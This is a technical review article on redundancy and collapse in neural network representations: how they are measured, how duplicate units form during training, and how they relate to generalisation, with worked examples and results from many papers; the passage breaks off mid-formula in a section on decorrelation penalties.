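# Feature redundancy and representation collapse in neural networks, and their relation to generalisation and robustness

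## Hidden units, representations and how their overlap is measured

Feature redundancy and representation collapse both leave part of a neural network's internal space unused. A layer is redundant when several of its units carry the same information. It has collapsed when different inputs produce similar representations, or representations that vary in only a few ways. Both occur in networks that work well and in networks that have failed, so researchers disagree about whether they help or harm accuracy on new data, usefulness for new tasks and resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs.

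### Layers, units and features

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It works in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using a matrix of adjustable weights, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ is the weight matrix, $b$ is a vector of constants and $\sigma$ is the non-linearity. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. All the activations of a layer for one input form the layer's representation of that input. A layer with 512 units represents each input as a point in 512-dimensional space, so ten thousand photographs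 form a cloud of ten thousand points. Measures of redundancy and collapse describe the shape of that cloud.

A feature is a property of the input that a layer responds to, such as a vertical edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. A feature sometimes has its own unit and sometimes corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case the features overlap, which is called superposition.

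In a network without non-linearities, single units would have no special significance. One could rotate a layer's output by any rotation matrix $O$, and the next layer could undo the rotation exactly, since $W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the same is true of real networks. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and randomly rotated a layer's values just before the non-linearity. They then froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, repeating the procedure layer by layer. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers kept random weights. So the axes matter in a trained non-linear network, and two sets of activations that differ only by a rotation need not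 be equally useful to later layers.

### Training, testing and attack

The last layer of a classifier produces one score $s_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when the correct class has probability 0.99, 0.11 when it has probability 0.9, and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. It never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the network classifies every training example correctly. At that stage, the loss can still be lowered by making the scores larger. Many training runs limit this growth with weight decay, which adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on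 large weights.

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance. For example, a network with 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy has a gap of seven percentage points. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so test accuracy is a fairly narrow measure, and three other tests go beyond it.

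Transfer means reusing a network on a task it was not trained for. The standard test is the linear probe, which freezes the network, feeds it the new data, and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), for example, use this test in *IConE* to evaluate their method for learning from medical images. A probe shows what a linear classifier can extract from the representations, so it may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

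Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source or class that was absent from the training data. A network trained on photographs of dogs but no sketches should still label a sketch of a dog as a dog. A network with no giraffe class cannot label a photograph of a giraffe correctly, so the best outcome is that the system flags the input as unfamiliar. A network can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

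An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The attacker may choose any $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$, and a common setting for small colour images is 8/255 of the brightness range. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the total size of the change, which the attacker may concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack overestimates it by missing perturbations that would cause errors.

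### Redundancy and three kinds of collapse

Units in a layer are redundant when they carry the same or strongly correlated information. Neural collapse happens late in the training of a classifier, when each class's representations shrink to one point and these points spread out symmetrically. It has four measurable parts, NC1 to NC4. In complete collapse, every input receives the same representation. In dimensional collapse, representations still differ between inputs but occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has.

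Complete collapse is mainly a hazard of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. A typical method trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops. Almpanakis and Kreshuk point out that a network can achieve this perfectly with a trivial solution, giving every image the same representation. Working methods therefore need an additional mechanism to rule it out. In the classification setting of *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), complete collapse removes all class structure and reduces accuracy to chance, which is $1/N$ for $N$ equally common classes.

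"Model collapse" now usually means that generative models get worse over successive generations as they train on the output of earlier models, as in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026). This differs from representation collapse because the definition doesn't concern the geometry of a layer. However, *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" for what is called complete collapse above.

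### Correlation between units

Take $N$ inputs and a layer of $d$ units. Write $h_i$ for the representation of input $i$ and $\bar h$ for the average representation. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each unit, and the entry $\Sigma_{jk}$ measures how much units $j$ and $k$ vary together. Dividing this entry by the product of the two units' standard deviations gives their correlation, $\rho_{jk} = \Sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}\Sigma_{kk}}$, which runs from $-1$ to $1$ and equals 1 when one unit is a copy of the other. To get one number for a whole layer, Zollikofer and colleagues standardise every unit to variance one and average the absolute covariance over all pairs.

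Other measures have similar names. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares units by the cosine between their incoming weights rather than by their activations. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, track the average cosine between the representations of different inputs. A high average means that the representations point in similar directions, which is a symptom of collapse but gives little information about whether two units are copies.

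Averaging over pairs can also hide redundancy altogether. Zollikofer and colleagues construct a layer in which all units but one are independent and the last is the sum of the others, rescaled to variance one. With 101 units, the average absolute correlation is about 0.002. Yet each unit is a linear function of the other 100, so the paper's measure of linear redundancy, the share of a unit's variance that the others can predict, reaches its maximum of 1. Only one unit is surplus, however, because after any one is removed, no remaining unit is an exact linear function of the rest. Both statistics also miss non-linear dependence. If one unit's activation is $x$, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another's is $x^2$, their correlation is zero although the first determines the second.

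### The spectrum and two ways to count directions

Overlap can also be measured from the whole cloud of activation vectors instead of from individual units. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the cloud's perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along one of them. Together the eigenvalues form the covariance spectrum, and their sum is the layer's total variance. The ordinary rank, which counts the eigenvalues above zero, is nearly useless on real activations because slight noise in every direction is enough to raise it to $d$, the number of units.

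Effective rank softens the count. Let $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of variance along axis $k$. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. The formula goes back to 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that could take fractional values, so that numerical methods could minimise it. They proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, reaching the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero values are equal. Their own example is a four-by-four matrix with a correlation parameter. At correlation zero the effective rank is 4. At 0.5 it is about 3.1 and at 0.9 about 1.5, while the ordinary rank stays at 4 throughout.

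The participation ratio does the same job with squares in place of logarithms:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Suppose a layer has four units, each of variance one. Units 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and units 3 and 4 are independent of everything else. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

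In a layer of four units with unit variance, two units are identical and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The two copies vary together along one axis with variance 2 and not at all along the perpendicular one, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their shares of the total variance are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, which have entropy $\frac12\log 2 + \frac12\log 4 \approx 1.04$, so the effective rank is $e^{1.04} \approx 2.83$. The participation ratio is $4^2/(4+1+1) \approx 2.67$, and the ordinary rank is 3. The effective rank and participation ratio are below 3 because the duplicated feature accounts for half of the variance. The average absolute correlation is one sixth, since one pair out of six has correlation 1 and the others have correlation 0.

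The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that both equal $K$ when $K$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The two can differ in other cases. If a layer has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, half the variance lies along one axis and the other half is spread across a hundred. The effective rank is then 20 and the participation ratio about 4, because the entropy formula gives more weight to the many weak directions than the squares do. Values of the two measures reported in different papers are therefore not interchangeable.

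### RankMe and the size of the sample

RankMe causes more confusion, because many people treat it as the effective rank. It applies Roy and Vetterli's formula to the singular values of the activation matrix, usually without subtracting the mean. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so a dominant direction counts for much less. The difference is negligible in the four-unit example, where the singular-value version gives 2.96 instead of 2.83, but it can be enormous in a real model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured a middle layer with 1,024 units in Qwen3-0.6B, a small, healthy language model. The covariance effective rank was 1.06, while RankMe was 120. A single direction carried 99.5% of the variance, a known effect in language models, where a few activations are extremely large. After Wang rescaled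 each token's vector to a common length, the covariance effective rank of the same layer was 309, so it would be wrong to read the 1.06 as collapse.

Sample size distorts the figures too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under mild assumptions, the participation ratio computed from $P$ inputs and $Q$ units follows roughly

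$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

With 200 inputs, 200 units and a true value of 100, the measured value is about 50. Comparing layers of different widths, or test sets of different sizes, therefore requires a correction, such as the one Chun and colleagues provide.

### What the measures confuse

Correlation between units depends on the choice of axes, and the spectrum does not. Consider two uncorrelated units with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and both units now have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The cloud has not changed shape. Its eigenvalues are still 1.9 and 0.1, and its effective rank is still about 1.22. Roy and Vetterli prove the general fact: a rotation never alters the effective rank. This is convenient for comparing networks, which may store the same information along different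 axes. It also means that the effective rank cannot reveal whether particular units are copies, and the experiment by Brown and colleagues gives a reason to care about particular units. (The invariance fails if one first standardises each unit to variance one. The unrotated pair would then score 2 and the rotated pair 1.22.)

A more serious problem is that effective rank and the participation ratio can fail to distinguish duplication from loss. If eight units carry four independent features, with each feature in two units, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the effective rank is 4. If eight units instead started with one independent feature each and four have since gone constant, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the effective rank is again 4. The participation ratio is also 4 in both cases. Rotating a pair of copies by 45 degrees turns two units that both carry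 $a$ into one that carries $\sqrt2\,a$ and one that is always zero. Rotating every pair this way turns the duplicated layer into the damaged layer with its surviving units scaled up, so no measure that is unaffected by rotation and scale can tell the two layers apart.

Correlation distinguishes the duplicated layer from the damaged one. Four of the 28 pairs of units in the duplicated layer have correlation 1, while the live units in the damaged layer are uncorrelated. But correlation does not show whether a layer is missing features. If the inputs vary in eight ways and the layer represents four of them twice, its activations can have the same statistics as those of a layer whose inputs vary in only four ways. Establishing a loss requires knowing which features the inputs contain and testing whether the layer represents each one, for example with a probe.

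Even a full list of features is not always enough to judge what a representation has lost. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) examines the scores researchers use to check whether a network has recovered the known factors behind artificial data. Its example is an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four vary freely. A representation that keeps only temperature and current has therefore lost no information, whereas one that keeps two of four independent quantities has lost half. The standard scores do not distinguish these cases, and one of them, which rates how cleanly each unit tracks a single factor, stays perfect even when nine of ten factors are missing.

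Neural collapse shows that a layer can have a low effective rank and still separate classes well. In a fully collapsed classifier with ten classes of equal size, the ten class points span nine directions with equal variance, so the effective rank is exactly 9 whether the layer has 64 units or 2,048. The classes are as far apart as symmetry allows, although a rank of 9 in 2,048 units could be read as severe dimensional collapse. Experiments are needed to determine whether low rank goes with poor performance.

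A direction with low variance can still carry information. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained 180 autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it from that code. An entry of the code is usually considered collapsed when its variance is 0.01 or less. This rule and a more careful one based on entropy agreed on more than 99% of entries, so there is little doubt about which entries had collapsed. After correcting for scale, however, Clapham and colleagues could still decode properties of the input from the collapsed entries, including its class label.

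## How several hidden units come to learn the same feature

Each hidden unit starts with its own random weights, so units that end up carrying the same feature must have become similar during training. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada counted these redundant units in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their algorithm starts with each unit's incoming weights in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, as long as the average cosine similarity between their members exceeds a threshold τ. It counts one member of each final cluster as distinct and the rest as redundant, so a layer of 100 units that forms 70 clusters has 30 redundant units.

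Ayinde and colleagues first trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The number of redundant units grew with depth and almost linearly with layer width. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, no pair of units had a cosine similarity above 0.4, but with four such layers, many pairs reached about 0.9. Redundancy nearly always rose with depth in networks that used the sigmoid, ELU or SeLU activation functions, while ReLU networks had the least redundancy. The choice of initial weights made little difference in shallow networks and some in deep ones, so the researchers concluded that network size and activation function affect redundancy most.

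One comparison on CIFAR-10 used four versions of VGG, an image classifier built from convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter counts as one unit. At a cosine threshold of τ = 0.7, 12.8% of the units were redundant in the version with 8 convolutional layers, 12.9% with 10, 37.2% with 13 and 60.3% with 16. Chance cannot produce such figures, because random vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46 degrees, so the percentages include units that are merely similar. They also depend heavily on the threshold, and lowering τ to 0.4 raises the 8-layer version's figure from 12.8% to 34.0%.

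### Why exact copies stay identical

Suppose that units $p$ and $q$ in one layer have the same incoming weights, the same bias and the same outgoing weights. They then produce the same activation for every input, $h_p = h_q$. To update the weights, training computes how strongly the loss responds to each unit's input:

$$\delta_p = \sigma'(w_p\cdot x+b_p)\sum_k v_{kp}\,\delta_k$$

Here $w_p$ and $b_p$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $p$, $v_{kp}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\delta_k$ is the equivalent of $\delta_p$ for unit $k$. Every term has the same value for $q$, so $\delta_p = \delta_q$. The gradient is $\delta_p x_j$ for the incoming weight from input $j$ and $\delta_k h_p$ for the outgoing weight to unit $k$, so both units have the same gradients. Gradient descent therefore changes both units by the same amount, and they stay identical.

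*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves that once two hidden units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot make them differ. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and the result holds for any learning rate and any choice of batches. It follows from a symmetry, since swapping two units together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 512 units contains 130,816 pairs that could become stuck in this way.

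Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, showed that units can remain copies of one another during training even if their individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights between groups of units agree. Their proof also covers momentum and Adam, two common refinements of SGD. They name weight decay as a possible exception, although it shrinks exact copies by the same factor. To test the result, they trained a small network, widened it with copies of its own units and continued training. The copies stayed together under SGD and Adam. A single step with added noise of about 1% of the gradient's size started them drifting apart, and dropout, which switches off random units at each step, also separated them. In vision transformers (image models built like language models), the copies separated but did not move far apart.

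The symmetry argument thus explains why copies persist but leaves open how they form, since randomly initialised units are never exactly equal.

### Small initial weights and condensation

One answer is that units turn towards the same few directions early in training, provided that the initial weights are very small. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, review the evidence for this effect, condensation. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\tanh(w_k\cdot x)$, trained with squared error on $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. At the start the output is almost zero, so the error on example $i$ is about $-y_i$ whatever the individual units do. Near zero, $\tanh(z)$ is also almost equal to $z$. Under these two approximations the incoming weights of unit $k$ change at the rate

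$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}\approx\frac{2a_k}{n}\sum_{i} y_i x_i$$

The sum is the same for every unit, so all the weight vectors move along a single line, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $a_k$. Because they start out tiny, they soon point almost exactly along it. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, a unit that points backwards computes the same feature with its sign reversed, so a layer of 1,000 units behaves much like a single unit.

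Other non-linearities allow more directions. With $x\tanh(x)$, for example, the units settle into two pairs of opposite directions. All units in a layer still follow the same equation of motion, so if it has fewer stable directions than there are units, some units must share one. The number of groups of aligned units usually rises during training, which lets the network fit more complicated functions.

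Xu, Zhang and Zhou also found condensation in image classifiers. They trained a network with one convolutional layer on MNIST until it classified every training image correctly. By then, its 32 filters had gathered around two opposite directions, but its initial weights had a standard deviation of only about one hundred-millionth. In a more ordinary case, the 18-layer classifier ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the filters of the last convolutional layer formed clear groups, but those of the first layer hardly did.

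How small the initial weights must be for units to condense onto the same features depends on the width of the layer. Suppose a layer of $m$ units has initial weights with standard deviation $m^{-\gamma}$. For two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, theorems show that the behaviour changes at $\gamma = 1/2$. When $\gamma < 1/2$, the incoming weights barely change relative to their initial size, so the units cannot condense. When $\gamma > 1/2$, the incoming weights change by many times their initial size, and in experiments the units condense. The popular Kaiming and Xavier initialisation schemes use $\gamma = 1/2$, so ordinary networks start near the boundary, where neither theorem applies.

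Dropout and weight decay can produce condensation without small initial weights. With dropout, the active units at each step have to make up for the dropped ones, which favours units with similar outputs. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used weight decay while fitting 200 ReLU units to four data points, starting from large weights. The network fitted the points within about 450 epochs (passes through the data), while its units still pointed in scattered directions. But weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, so a small error always remains, and this error slowly turns each unit towards one of a few directions. As the weights shrink, the error grows and turns them faster. By epoch 80,000 the units had formed tight groups. Xu, Lin and colleagues also saw weights align in a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models,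 but with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.8, compared with 0.01 in the transformer experiments that Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe.

### How gradient noise merges units

Condensation depends on the average gradient. Chen and colleagues identified a separate pull that comes from the noise in SGD's estimate of it. Simplify the difference between two units' weights to one number, $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the units are copies, and neither the gradient nor its noise can separate them. Close to zero, both effects are proportional to $\theta$:

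$$d\theta = -c\,\theta\,dt + s\,\theta\,dB$$

The constant $c$ is the curvature of the loss, and is positive if separating the units raises the loss. The constant $s$ sets the strength of the noise, and $dB$ is a random increment. The noise multiplies $\theta$ by a random factor, and repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a number. For example, if each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall together leave 75% of the starting value.

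In this simplified model, $\theta$ shrinks towards zero whenever $c + s^2/2 > 0$. Units can therefore merge even when $c$ is negative, that is, when keeping them apart would lower the training loss. The term $s^2$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the model predicts more merging at high learning rates and with small batches.

Chen and colleagues rely on experiments and a two-unit toy model for their account of identical units in real networks. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using a smooth relative of ReLU. Many layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming weights and nearly identical outgoing weights. These clusters are stronger evidence for the symmetric state than the counts by Ayinde and colleagues, which compared only incoming weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as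 predicted. Changes in batch size had irregular effects, which the simple model does not explain.

### What happens as layers widen

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the usual size and estimated how many units were prunable and how many were redundant. A prunable unit can be removed without much change to the network's output. The researchers estimated the number of prunable units by removing random units until 20% of the predicted labels had changed. A redundant unit's activations are a linear combination of those of other units. The researchers estimated the number of redundant units as the layer's width minus the number of directions needed to cover 95% of its variance. Like effective rank, this estimate can't distinguish duplicated features from lost ones.

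Doubling the width more than doubled the number of surplus units in every case except redundant units in Inception-v3 (a large image classifier) and prunable units in a ResNet trained on random labels. The number of other units also rose, but more slowly. The number of redundant units grew even in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so duplication does not require a real pattern in the labels and does not guarantee good test accuracy.

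A unit that has an exact copy can still be unsafe to remove. Casper and colleagues construct a layer in which every unit has an exact copy, and the two outgoing weights are $\tfrac12(\theta+b)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-b)$. These weights sum to $\theta$, so the pair has the same effect as a single unit with weight $\theta$. If $b$ is large, removing either copy changes the output drastically. Casper and colleagues also found that changing only the variance of the initial weights in AlexNets, an older type of image classifier, changed the proportions of prunable and redundant units that the trained networks developed.

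Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how much of a layer a new task needs. They trained linear probes on random subsets of units from the last hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet. A probe on 20% of ResNet50's 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets gave nearly the same result, so the useful information was spread throughout the layer. The table shows the share of units that they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

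| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16, a vision transformer | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The amount of spare capacity depends on the task and the network, including the network's width. ResNet50 could lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers. When Nanda and colleagues gave ResNet50 a last hidden layer of only 8 units, the probe needed nearly all of them.

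The units need not be copies of each other to produce these results. Once $k$ exceeded about 20% of the layer's units, $k$ random units did about as well as the $k$ directions with the most variance, which can happen if each unit carries a different mixture of the same few features. Nanda and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 with a penalty on correlations between units, and random subsets of its units worked about as well as before.

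### Duplication in transformers and large models

Recent work also finds duplicate units in transformers, especially during prolonged training. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, on 40 five-class image tasks in sequence. As training accuracy fell, duplicate units or dead units, which no longer respond, became more common, depending on the architecture. Normalisation layers, which keep the inputs to each unit within a standard range, reduced both.

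In large language models, most of the evidence concerns how many dimensions a task needs. Text-embedding models turn a passage into one long vector for search or classification. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two such models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little classification performance when cut to 8 dimensions, about 0.2% of the original. Another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128 dimensions, an eighth of its length, so redundancy is not universal. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed up to half of the dimensions at random with only minor losses in search and classification. As with ResNet50, such cuts do not show whether the discarded dimensions were copies.

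Units can also be compared by what they respond to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores redundancy by how similar the units' concepts are, but warns that similar concepts need not have the same function. For example, the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are similar in meaning, but a model may need separate units to tell the two animals apart.

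Switching units off is a more direct test. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They found six units, each in a different layer, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the model's predictions substantially, with a median change of 4.99 on a scale where zero means no change. They then kept only these six units and four others that are active on most kinds of text, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers. The median change was 0.053. The six units partly substitute for one another although no two share a layer, so a count that clusters units one layer at a time would miss them.

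## Redundant units, test accuracy and tolerance to lost units

Wider layers have more redundant units, and wider networks also tend to classify new images better. Some researchers argue that redundant units are useful because the network can average several noisy versions of the same feature. Others see them as waste that encourages overfitting, in which a network fits patterns in the training set that do not recur in new data. These researchers add a training penalty that makes units less similar. Both groups have measured gains in test accuracy.

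### Clones in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on the task of telling odd from even MNIST digits. They then took the widest network for each task, kept a random chunk of $w$ units in its last hidden layer and set all the others to zero. Without any retraining, they measured the test error of 500 random chunks of each size. Small chunks did badly but improved quickly as they grew. Beyond a critical size, a chunk was about as accurate as a complete network with a last layer of that width, and its test error followed

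$$E(w)\approx E_\infty+\frac{c}{\sqrt{w}}$$

$c$ is a constant, and $E_\infty$ is the error of an ensemble that averages the outputs of 20 separately trained networks of the greatest width. Quadrupling the chunk's size therefore halves the amount by which its error exceeds $E_\infty$.

Doimo and colleagues call a chunk above the critical size a clone, because it can replace the whole layer. A clone classifies the training set almost perfectly by itself. The critical size was about 50 units for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. A linear map from a clone's activations also reproduces the full layer's activations almost exactly, and the small residual errors are nearly uncorrelated between units. In smaller chunks the residuals are large and correlated, because a missing feature causes errors in every unit that depends on it. On this account, extra units learn new features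 in a narrow network but form more noisy copies of existing features in a wide one. The 512-unit layer of the CIFAR-10 network would hold about five clones.

A short calculation shows why such copies could lower the error. Suppose that $m$ copies of a feature have activations $s+\varepsilon_1,\dots,s+\varepsilon_m$, where $s$ is the feature's true value and each error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

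$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

With $\sigma=1$ and independent errors, the typical error (the square root of this variance) is 0.5 for 4 copies, 0.25 for 16 and 0.125 for 64. With $\rho=0.2$ it is 0.63 for 4 copies, 0.5 for 16 and 0.46 for 64, and it cannot fall below about 0.45. Exact copies, such as the identical units that SGD cannot separate, have $\rho=1$, so averaging them does not reduce the error.

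The calculation describes noise in a feature, and relating that noise to classification error takes a further step. For example, the squared error of the average falls as $1/m$, while its square root falls as $1/\sqrt m$. Doimo and colleagues also note that Geiger and colleagues had found test error falling in inverse proportion to width in networks without weight decay. The square-root law is consistent with the averaging account but doesn't prove it.

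### Where the pattern fails

Clones appeared only when Doimo and colleagues used weight decay and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. Without weight decay, the residuals of the same CIFAR-10 network stayed correlated throughout training, and its chunks did not follow the square-root law. With weight decay, the full network reached zero training error at about epoch 160. Chunks of 128 and 256 units reached zero training error over the next 20 epochs, while the test error fell slightly.

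The pattern also failed for ResNet50 on ImageNet, even at four times the usual width, with 8,192 units in the last hidden layer. It still misclassified about 8% of its training images. The error of its chunks fell faster than the square-root law predicts, so the chunks were still missing features, and even 4,096 units could not reconstruct the rest of the layer. Doimo and colleagues conclude that 8,192 units are too few to represent ImageNet's features redundantly. Test accuracy still rose from 77.6% at the usual width to 79.5% at four times that width, so something other than clones must account for part of the benefit of width.

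Nanda and colleagues found redundancy in an ordinary ResNet50, but their test was easier to pass than Doimo and colleagues' test. Their retrained probes only had to come close to the full layer's accuracy, whereas Doimo and colleagues kept the original output weights and required a chunk of the layer to reproduce the whole layer.

In two further experiments, Doimo and colleagues varied the width of different parts of a network. When they widened only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network, its test error stayed about the same. When they held the last layer of another network at 128 units and widened the layers before it, the test error fell roughly according to the square-root law. The gain therefore depends on the width of the whole network, not just on the number of clones in the last layer. Based on the averaging formula, one reason may be that extra units reading from the same narrow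 layer share its errors.

### Penalising correlated units

The opposite view starts from overfitting. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, noticed that more training data and dropout both narrowed the generalisation gap on CIFAR-100, and that the covariance between hidden units fell at the same time. To find out whether lower covariance could itself reduce overfitting, they added a penalty, DeCov, to the training loss:

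$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}}=\frac12\sum_{j\neq k}\Sigma_{jk}^2$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over one batch. The sum leaves out the diagonal, so each unit can still vary as much as it likes. For a given image, the push on unit $j$ adds up contributions from all the other units. A unit $k$ contributes most if it usually varies with $j$ and is far from its average on that image.

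Cogswell and colleagues trained a network with a shared layer of 500 units to name two MNIST digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test images the two digits were unrelated. Test accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% with neither dropout nor the DeCov penalty, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. The penalty weakened a false association between two different features, which is not the same as removing duplicates of one feature.

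On ordinary images the results varied. The table gives accuracy on unseen images, with the generalisation gap in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Data | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2 (24.8) | 77.5 (21.7) | 79.7 (9.1) | 79.8 (8.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.5 (61.3) | 43.6 (43.8) | 40.3 (37.6) | 45.1 (27.4) |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.7 (13.0) | 59.0 (12.4) | 58.9 (9.5) | 59.1 (9.2) |

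The smaller gaps come mainly from lower training accuracy, so they overstate the gains in test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DeCov cut the gap by 15.7 points: test accuracy rose by 4.5 points and training accuracy fell by 11.2. On ImageNet, it cut the gap by 3.5 points but improved accuracy on unseen images by only 0.2. With another ImageNet classifier, AlexNet, dropout alone usually did best.

DeCov has a technical weakness too. If a network shrinks all the activations in a layer tenfold, the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000, and the next layer can restore the output by using weights ten times as large. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023), in *WLD-Reg*, proposed an alternative that compares activations directly. The similarity of units $j$ and $k$ over $N$ images is

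$$s_{jk}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\gamma\,|h_{ij}-h_{ik}|\big)$$

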